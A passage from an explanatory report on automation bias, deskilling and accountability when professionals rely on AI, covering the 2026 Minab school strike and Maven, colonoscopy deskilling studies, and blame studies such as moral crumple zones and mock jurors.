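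The third row is doubtful evidence for Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that the cadets and civilians were equally averse to correct advice. People could reject correct advice only if their first answer was wrong, so the cadets' figure of 44.4% would mean that they started with a wrong answer in at least that share of trials. They had been wrong in only 23% of practice rounds. Time pressure would have caused some extra mistakes, but the figure probably also includes many trials in which the cadet and the AI both had the right answer, so the cadet had no reason to change it. The civilians were wrong in nearly half of their practice rounds, so more of their 45.1% may be real rejections. The cadets might therefore have been better than the civilians at accepting good advice too.

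The experiment can't show that military training caused the cadets' advantage. Cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, and someone who is sure of an answer has less reason to take advice. West Point also selects its students, so they may have differed from other young people before their training began. Only 45% of the cadets contacted completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest.

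The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice accuracy, sex, age, trust in AI and background in AI. But they couldn't adjust for the year, because every civilian answered in 2022 and every cadet in 2025. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by 2025 many people had seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer. Background in AI made no detectable difference in this analysis, which is weak evidence against the idea that West Point's lessons about AI explain the result. A stronger study would test the same cadets before and after a course and compare them with cadets who hadn't taken it yet.

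The cadets did respond to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was described as having "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when testing was still going on. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human hardly mattered. The civilians' behaviour barely changed with the description. Relying more on a well-tested system would make sense in a real unit, but it couldn't help in the experiment because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

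All of this evidence concerns wrong advice about something the participants could see. It doesn't cover cases where people miss a problem because the AI failed to mention it, which are closer to what seems to have happened in Iran.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had once been part of it.

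The US has not officially accepted responsibility, though Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In March a preliminary military inquiry found that an American Tomahawk missile had hit the school, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The fullest account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation from September, based on information from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarises the investigation and lists AI as one of several causes, though its headline goes further than Bloomberg's findings.

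US databases still listed the school as a military site. According to Bloomberg, walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of the *Times* report, explains that intelligence officers are supposed to check older entries against newer images. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps the targeting data, had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China rather than on Iran's navy. In March, investigators didn't yet know how the old entry had reached Central Command.

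Bloomberg reported that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. The officers who planned the strike would therefore not have seen the note, however careful they were. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders did receive separate database warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. They bypassed these warnings for what two sources called "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. CNN's sources said this contributed directly to the strike.

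Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm looked at the Minab site before the strike.

Bloomberg's sources said staff used Maven to build and vet lists of proposed targets in minutes, work that had once taken hours. With more than 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, staff had much less time for each target than in earlier wars.

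Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

If the staff relied on Maven to check the age of its data, they showed automation bias. But Maven may not have malfunctioned, and the staff could have misunderstood what it was supposed to do. More practice at reading satellite images would not have corrected that misunderstanding. They needed to know whether Maven checked the data's age, and someone could have told them in a sentence.

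### People, software or both

In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. They said a site like the Minab base would have been a deliberate target on a long-standing list, and that staff would have removed it if anyone had identified it as a school. The *Times* reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame, and that Claude didn't directly create targets.

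The September account doesn't really contradict this, because relying too much on software is a human error, and Bloomberg's sources also named old data, staffing cuts and haste. The accounts leave Maven's role unclear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site, which could mean anything from identifying the site to moving an old entry up a list. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That may well be right, and it matters for blame, but it doesn't show what the person knew or how long they had to decide.

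If the database entry had been correct, the site would almost certainly have come off the list, with or without Maven. Planners might still have struck the school without Maven, because the error was older than the software's role in the war. But they couldn't have prepared as many targets so quickly without it, and a slower campaign would have given someone a better chance to look at a recent image. I think the old data was the underlying cause of the mistake, and haste and misplaced trust in Maven removed chances to catch it.

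Greater skill would have helped at only some of these points. Almost anyone could have recognised the football pitch in the 2018 image. Staff also had to know that the entry was old and that Maven hadn't checked it, and they needed permission to delay a strike while they looked. That permission depends more on commanders than on the reviewer's ability.

### Checks added after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

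Some targeting experts also want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. That would suit this kind of error well because the comparison would run even if the reviewer suspected nothing. But Maven still can't correct the military's main databases, so an old entry can stay there after Maven has flagged it, and another office may use it.

The new flags will probably save a lot of time. Suppose 10 of 10,000 planned targets have become civilian sites, and the software flags nine of them along with 5% of the genuine military targets. Staff would have to examine about 509 targets instead of 10,000. At 20 minutes each, that is about 170 hours instead of more than 3,300.

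But only about one flag in 57 would point to a civilian site, and reviewers who see so many false alarms could easily start to dismiss the flags. The tenth civilian site would have no flag. Like the medical students who trusted prescribing software when it gave no alert, targeting staff could assume that somebody has checked a target without a flag. As a precaution, people could examine a random sample of unflagged targets, which would also show how many civilian sites the software misses.

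### A review that nobody outside has read

The Pentagon had not released its review by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. The officer in charge reportedly submitted a first version to Central Command in April. A US official told CNN that the review was delayed for further investigation because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. President Trump has said he doesn't think a conclusive report is possible.

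The Pentagon has not published the review, so most of the detail about Minab comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own office or damage another. Commercial satellite images provide firmer evidence about the building. The claims about what staff expected from Maven are the hardest to check, and they matter most for judging how people worked with the software.

The delay also affects the people who choose targets now. Cohen's sources said that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. In his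 experience, unchallenged false assumptions often led to civilian deaths, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster.

An analyst who approves a building as a target from an old file won't learn whether the decision was right unless someone reports back. Cohen's sources said that Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with service members involved in the Minab strike, while other commanders who could have used the interviews were still launching strikes.

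## Do skills fade, or fail to form, when a machine helps?

Doctors may do worse without AI once they are used to having it, but nobody has shown that they lose the skill permanently. The best-known evidence is a Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. After AI was introduced, doctors there found fewer growths when working without it than they had before, but there are several possible reasons. A Norwegian trial that introduced AI and then removed it found no clear lasting change.

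In a randomized trial, people learned less when a machine did the work. But the participants were software engineers doing a single task, so the trial is weak evidence about a doctor's or lawyer's whole training.

### Three reasons for doing worse without the machine

A doctor who does badly on a day without AI may have lost a skill through lack of use. The doctor may also still have the skill but look less carefully, having got used to the software marking things. A younger doctor may never have learned to do the task alone. These explanations lead to different expectations:

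| | Lost skill | Lower effort | Skill never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | People who once did the task well | Anyone used to the machine | People who trained with the machine |
| When it appears | After months or years with little practice | Possibly within days | When trainees first work alone |
| Result on an unaided test that the person takes seriously | Poor | As good as before | Poor |
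| What happens if the machine goes away for good | Slow recovery with practice | Quick recovery | The person has to learn from the start |

Researchers could separate lost skill from lower effort by testing doctors on recorded examinations without AI and telling them that the test counts. Doctors who had only become less careful should do as well as they used to. Researchers could also remove the AI permanently and measure how fast performance recovers.

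Testing for never-skilling requires a different comparison, because beginners have no earlier performance against which to measure a decline. Researchers would have to assign some trainees to learn with AI and others without it, then test both groups unaided. They would also have to follow the trainees for years, since someone who is behind after six months might catch up.

Records of how people use AI can't replace such tests. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that these records show which tasks people bring to an AI system and what they produce with it, but not whether they get better at doing the tasks alone. Fan proposes linking the records, with users' consent, to separate tests of ability, and varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation.

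### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors can remove them during a colonoscopy, so a common measure of a doctor's quality is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used this measure at four Polish centres that introduced AI in November and December 2021.

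The software, Olympus's ENDO-AID, marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. After its introduction, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

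| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations with an adenoma or cancer | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

The growths the doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones. In both periods, the doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas per examination (0.062 and 0.063), and these are the adenomas most likely to become cancer. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* quotes the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique, who found it reassuring that cancer detection didn't fall. But the doctors found only six cancers before AI arrived and eight in later examinations without it, so the study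 could easily have missed a change.

### Busier clinics and different patients

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, shortly after the centres introduced AI. The centres could then take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried.

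The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. If the doctors were hurrying, their withdrawal times would probably have been shorter. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap.

The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over, compared with 14.8% of younger ones. At those rates, reducing the share of older patients by 5 percentage points would lower the detection rate by about one point. The share of men rose, which should have raised detection. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but split age into only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over. Zhou thinks other differences between the groups probably remained.

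The results with AI on also cast doubt on the idea that its absence caused the fall. An earlier trial found that this software raised detection by about 20%. If the doctors had kept their old ability and added the AI, they should have found adenomas in about 34% of examinations. They found them in 25.3%, lower than before they had any AI, although that difference could be due to chance.

Something therefore seems to have lowered detection on days with AI too. Busier clinics or different patients could explain this. Doctors could also have become less careful in general, which would lower detection even with AI because it can only mark a growth that the doctor has brought into view. The study doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

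A few doctors may also account for much of the result. The rate for the five women among the 19 fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall drop would have been about 2 points instead of 6. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, and the researchers warn that they had too few examinations to judge individual doctors.

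Luck could also explain why the best centres seemed to decline most. Budzyń and colleagues mention that these centres may just have had an unusually good three months beforehand. Siddique instead took the pattern as a sign that top performers are at the greatest risk.

### Lost skill or changed habits?

Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill within three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

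The researchers' explanation is closer to reduced effort than to lost ability. They think regular use of AI may make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths. That experiment measured behaviour only with the AI on, so it shows how a bad habit might start but not whether it continues with the AI off.

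Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation, "skill reallocation", in a letter to the journal with the same title as the study. When software reliably looks for growths, doctors might spend less attention on finding them and more on tasks such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. The letter argues that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is missing or wrong. This is a reasonable point about doctors' time, but the study didn't measure whether they improved at anything else.

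In a letter printed alongside the one from van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried that the study might understate the harm because its main measure left out sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancer. The study's researchers agreed in their reply that any loss might be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort, but said this needed testing. They described their study as a way to generate hypotheses, not as definitive evidence.

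Some of the commentary is less cautious. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes Omer Ahmad of University College London, who called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

The researchers also raised a possible problem for earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy. If doctors who use AI on some days become worse on days without it, a trial that compares colonoscopies with and without AI will exaggerate how much AI helps. Zhou replied that this is hard to judge without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had also been using AI.

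### When Norwegian doctors gave the AI back

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial that separates temporary from lasting effects better than the Polish study does. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did a series of colonoscopies without AI, then a series with Medtronic's GI Genius, then another without AI. The trial covered 5,013 examinations between November 2021 and June 2025.

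The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, including an adenoma.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

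This fits the idea that people make less effort while they are used to having AI, but is far from proof. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so the trial does not rule out a lasting loss nearly as large as the Polish drop.

The Norwegian measure could also have missed the kind of change seen in the Polish doctors, because it did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before. If AI mainly makes doctors worse at finding tiny growths, the Norwegian results would barely change.

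Another possible reason for the lack of decline is that AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors. The researchers suggest that some may have been averse to using it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who mostly ignored the AI would have had little reason to look less carefully themselves.

A longer Japanese study, summarized in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others didn't change significantly. But doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, and no group worked entirely without AI, so it's unclear whether they would have improved more without it.

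*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the harm would occur only while doctors were using the AI, and a test of their unaided skill wouldn't reveal it. But the study didn't randomize patients, so the two groups may have differed.

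### Pilots and accountants

Airlines have used autopilots for much longer than hospitals have used AI, so pilots provide better evidence of how skills change over a career. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Their ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognizing a failed instrument.

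Pilots probably try hard when they know researchers are grading them in a simulator, so lower effort is an unlikely explanation. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots. Some may always have been weak at these tasks, so the study can't show how much of the problem came from automation.

Manual control may decline too. In their reply, the Polish researchers cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation reduces pilots' manual skills. That study compared pilots with different amounts of recent practice, and those with less practice flew a manual approach less precisely. The two studies are compatible if manual control gets a little worse without practice but remains good enough for most flights.

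If thinking fades faster than hand control, the type of software matters. A radiologist who uses detection software still looks at every image, but a doctor who asks a language model for a list of possible diagnoses may skip trying to think of them. The aviation results suggest that the language model puts skills at greater risk, though nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of software in doctors.

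The clearest example of people losing a skill comes from accounting. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study, led by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than ten years. When they lost the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Lower effort can't easily explain this, because the accountants still had to do the work and no longer had the software. Forgetting is also far more plausible over ten years than over three months. But the study covered only one group, with no comparable accountants who had kept doing the tasks by hand. It shows that such a loss can happen, but it doesn't establish how common the loss is or how long people take to recover.

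### Fifty-two software engineers

The best experimental evidence on learning comes from Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants. In a randomized trial, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task that required them to learn something new. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant built on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had learned, without AI.

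The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. Those who had used AI did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, according to Lenharo. This is worrying because engineers have to find errors when they check an AI's work.

The AI didn't save the engineers a significant amount of time either, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes in its summary of the trial. Those who left the work to the AI had the lowest scores. But the trial randomized only who had AI, and the engineers chose how to use it, so those who delegated may have been less interested in learning or less able to begin with.

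The trial measured something close to never-skilling, but on a very small scale. The engineers took the quiz right after the task, so it can't show whether someone who had to use the new material every day might soon have learned it anyway. The trial also can't show what happens to skills the engineers already had.

Using AI doesn't always prevent learning. The customer-support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study seemed to keep some of their improvement when the AI was down, and Gemini didn't reduce the Minnesota law students' comprehension.

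These results may differ because of what people did with the AI's answers. Support agents quickly see how customers react to a suggested reply, while an engineer can accept working code without understanding why it works. If so, AI should harm learning most when people can produce good work without understanding the reasoning behind it. None of the three studies tested this directly.

### Doctors who learn with AI from the start

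A patient with chest pain might have a heart attack, a muscle strain or something else. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) cites a US study of more than 42 million emergency visits for chest pain, in which only 5.1% of patients had acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The doctor therefore has to start by thinking of several possible causes. The article argues that if AI always lists those causes, trainees will practise comparing and supervising answers but may never learn to come up with their own.

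Experienced doctors whose skills have faded can generally relearn them faster than they learned them the first time. They may also notice when their work gets worse, because they once worked carefully alone. A trainee who has always started from the AI's list has no unaided work to compare it with, and may not realize that anything is missing.

This makes never-skilling potentially more serious than deskilling, but not permanent. A doctor can still learn to reason at 35 if the hospital finds the time and the teachers. The argument also depends on the skill still being worth having. Supporters of AI dispute this, pointing to surgical techniques that patients no longer need. Their reply is weak for diagnosis at present, because doctors need much the same reasoning to notice when the AI's list is wrong.

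Trainees could also adopt the AI's errors as their own. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that calls this "mis-skilling". A test that measured only whether trainees could work without AI might miss it, because a trainee could answer confidently unaided and still repeat a mistake learned from the AI.

*AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, September 2026) is a personal account by Rachael Bedard, a doctor who teaches students and residents. Bedard describes using AI all the time and becoming a better doctor with it, but worries that it makes trainees worse. Bedard feels confident about having mastered what doctors do, but less so about keeping up with constantly changing medical facts.

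The two halves of this account are consistent. Someone who already knows how to assess a patient can use AI to look up a fact and judge whether it matters, while a student may also use it for the assessment. But the account is one teacher's impression, and it doesn't show that today's residents reason worse than earlier ones did at the same stage.

In a 2026 survey of US health-care workers reported by Lenharo, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey did not measure whether they had lost any. *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that new doctors may be the most exposed, because they have little experience of doing the work before automation. The article reviews the arguments and earlier research but has no new data.

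Very little direct evidence exists on trainees' unaided skills. The closest comes from the seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial. They found more polyps with AI, and their results afterwards did not differ significantly from their results before it. This is mildly reassuring, but they had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so they had learned the basics without this software. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

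The Norwegian trial can't show whether its doctors learned as much as they would have without AI. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last series, and one might expect a fairly new doctor to improve in that time. Perhaps they didn't because AI hindered their learning. But Pedersen and colleagues also cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so the doctors may have had little left to learn. A comparison group that never used AI would have helped settle this.

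Most other experiments with residents and students measure how well they do with the AI switched on, and they show why never-skilling would matter. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, beginners did much worse than very experienced radiologists when the AI's suggestions were wrong. If trainees never develop the experts' skill, hospitals may eventually have senior radiologists who are as easily misled as beginners. The experiment can't show whether that will happen, because its experts may have spent years practicing without AI.

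It is also too early for long-term results on chatbots. US medical students who graduated in 2026 started their four-year course a few months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They are roughly the first class to have had such tools for nearly all of medical school, and most are now in their first year as residents.

### Law and the military

There is almost no long-term evidence on whether lawyers, judges or military staff lose skills, or fail to acquire them, when they use software. Rinta-Kahila expects that young people in law and accounting may not understand the foundations of their work without hands-on experience. This is a forecast based partly on the accountants, not a finding about lawyers.

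The Minnesota experiments measured what law students could do within hours of using AI, but didn't follow junior lawyers who had drafted with it for years. Virginia's judges have used risk scores at sentencing since the early 2000s, which would be long enough to study, but the research looked at sentences and reoffending, not at whether judges had become worse at assessing a defendant without a score.

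Law also has no simple equivalent of the adenoma detection rate. A lawyer can lose a case after excellent research or win one after poor research, so results in court are a poor measure of one person's skill. Researchers would probably have to give lawyers the same problem to solve without AI and have experts grade the answers, as the Minnesota researchers did with students, and repeat the exercise over several years.

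The West Point experiment tested cadets in a single session, so it can't show how years of using AI would affect them. There seems to be no public measure of how well newer Maven users would manage without it. Armed forces may have measured this in their own exercises and kept the results secret.

An army could test this fairly easily with recorded drone video in which it already knows where the vehicles are. It could ask analysts who trained before and after Maven to find them without the software. Those who trained before Maven would also have more experience, so a fair test would need some new analysts trained without it.

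## Who answers for the decision, and does that become harder?

The person who signs a decision usually still answers for it, even if software proposed it. Answering for it seems to be getting harder. Signers may have to justify a conclusion they didn't reach themselves, and mock jurors are harsher on a radiologist who missed a brain bleed if an AI had found it. Many policies also require a person to oversee the software without requiring evidence that people can do this well.

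### Answers without reasons

The ethical case for thinking that assistance makes a professional's job more demanding goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who signs a decision that could gravely harm another person owes that person reasons for it.
2. A recommendation can supply the answer without the reasons.
3. The signer must then either work out the reasons or defer to the software.
4. Deferring isn't good enough, because "the system is usually right" isn't a reason about this particular person.

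If all this is correct, the person who signs off on the decision needs nearly as much skill as someone who decides alone, and also has to be willing to disagree with the machine.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) defends a version of this argument. In its example, a radiologist sees a lung nodule with spiky edges in a patient who has smoked a lot. Both are warning signs, but the software labels the nodule benign, and the radiologist sends the patient home because the software has a good record. The paper argues that such a mistake is morally worse than the same mistake by a fully automated system, because the radiologist was there to weigh the evidence.

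The claim that whoever signs a decision owes reasons for it is strongest in court, where a defendant who is sent to jail can ask why and may be able to appeal. A patient may mostly want the right diagnosis, and could sensibly prefer an accurate machine to a thoughtful doctor who is wrong more often. Nobody explains a military strike to the people it hits, so the duty in war can only be to have reasons that would hold up in a later inquiry.

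Only some software gives reasons for its recommendations. A risk score gives a judge almost none. A language model can write out reasons, but they may be convincing and wrong, like some of the citations that misled the physicians in Chanda's study.

A decision-maker can also take a middle course between working out all the reasons and deferring. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers. The officer has good grounds to doubt the system's "high risk" label for a gig worker, even without being able to redo the calculation. This takes skill, but probably less than assessing every loan without the system.

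### Laboratory tests and colleagues

One objection is that professionals have always relied on work they don't check themselves. A doctor who treats a patient for high potassium doesn't repeat the laboratory's analysis, and the laboratory's reliability is a good reason to believe the result.

A doctor who receives a potassium level still has to decide what it means for this patient, and can order another test if it doesn't fit the symptoms. But when software recommends a treatment, its recommendation is already an answer to the question the doctor was supposed to answer.

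This reply doesn't work for colleagues, though. A surgeon may remove part of a lung almost entirely because a pathologist has found cancer in a sample. But the pathologist signs the report, can explain it and may have to defend it in court. A doctor who relies on a colleague's judgment therefore shares some of the responsibility with that colleague, while one who relies on software may keep most of it.

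Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system is much better than people at a task whose results they can't check in a reasonable time. They mainly criticize what they call strong automation bias, following the software after seeing evidence that it is wrong. They regard failing to look at the evidence at all as closer to ordinary negligence.

In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance. They abandoned their own assessment for the AI's in 67 cases, which improved the answer in 29 and made it worse in 38. So experts do give up correct judgments, but it is harder to say when they were at fault, because the good and bad switches may have looked the same to them at the time.

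Klingbeil and colleagues found clearer evidence of people acting against their own judgment in a money game. Players saw a partner's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate. Among those who thought the partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when an AI recommended it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Doctors have more training and more at stake than these players, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

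### Moral skill and practice

People who rarely have to work out the reasons for grave decisions may get worse at doing so. Vallor called this moral deskilling in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) and extended the idea beyond war in 2015.

Her argument starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues through practice. Someone learns honesty by telling the truth many times and finding out when, how and to whom to tell it. Soldiers likewise learn restraint by making decisions about force and getting corrections from more experienced people. Even with good intentions, an unpractised person may not notice what matters in an unfamiliar situation.

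Vallor's main example is an officer with a veto over semi-autonomous weapons. The officer may supervise dozens of drones at once and have a fraction of a second for each veto, which leaves no time to investigate or reflect. Approving or vetoing attacks takes a much narrower set of skills than deciding on them. Vallor also doubts that anyone can become a good judge of such decisions without having made similar ones.

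Vallor answers the objection that soldiers have always made snap decisions by arguing that a practised person can see the right course quickly, so earlier practice matters more when time is short. Her example applies less well to officers who use a system like Maven to plan a strike hours ahead, since they still have time to weigh the danger to bystanders. She also suggests that software could improve soldiers' moral skill by showing them more of what matters morally on the battlefield.

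The evidence for moral deskilling is thin. Vallor herself treats whether a given technology causes deskilling as an empirical question, and nobody seems to have measured soldiers' moral judgment before and after years of working with such systems. Guneysu (2026) examines two military case studies, only one of which involves heavy use of autonomous or decision-support systems. The two cases also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the software's effect.

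Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that drone pilots in Ukraine have shown that soldiers' virtues still matter. But many of those pilots steer their drones by hand, so they may be getting the practice that Vallor fears others will lose. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, questions whether "deskilling" is the right concept for analysing autonomous weapons.

The leniency of Virginia's sentencing judges towards young people with high risk scores is mildly reassuring, because it was more a moral judgment than a prediction. But they received scores in only some of their cases and continued to sentence people themselves.

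Vallor also thinks that losing these skills would be bad even if machines made better decisions. That claim is much harder to defend, because an army that kept its soldiers morally skilled but killed more civilians as a result would have trouble justifying this to the families. Vallor accepts that lower casualties would count in any moral assessment, and she would prefer to automate only where human judgment consistently fails badly.

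### Moral crumple zones

The person who signs may also take the blame for things they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot then raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The controls didn't let each pilot feel what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped at the steepest angles and came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

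American headlines focused on the pilots, though the articles reported further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. The pilots made a fatal mistake, but other people had made it more likely.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

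Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine led to six known massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story came out. Elish therefore expects operators to take the blame, as "moral crumple zones", mostly right after a highly publicised accident, when they could see that something was wrong but weren't in a good position to fix it.

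Someone who approved the Minab strike relying on an outdated database entry could easily end up in this position. Lawyers fined for citing invented cases are different, because they could have looked the cases up. Elish's examples are a handful of well-known accidents, so they can't show how common the pattern is. She also studied how the public perceives blame, not what courts decide.

### What mock jurors think of a missed brain bleed

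Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about an AI system. The table shows the results for the brain bleed case.

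| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and that they sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes errors.

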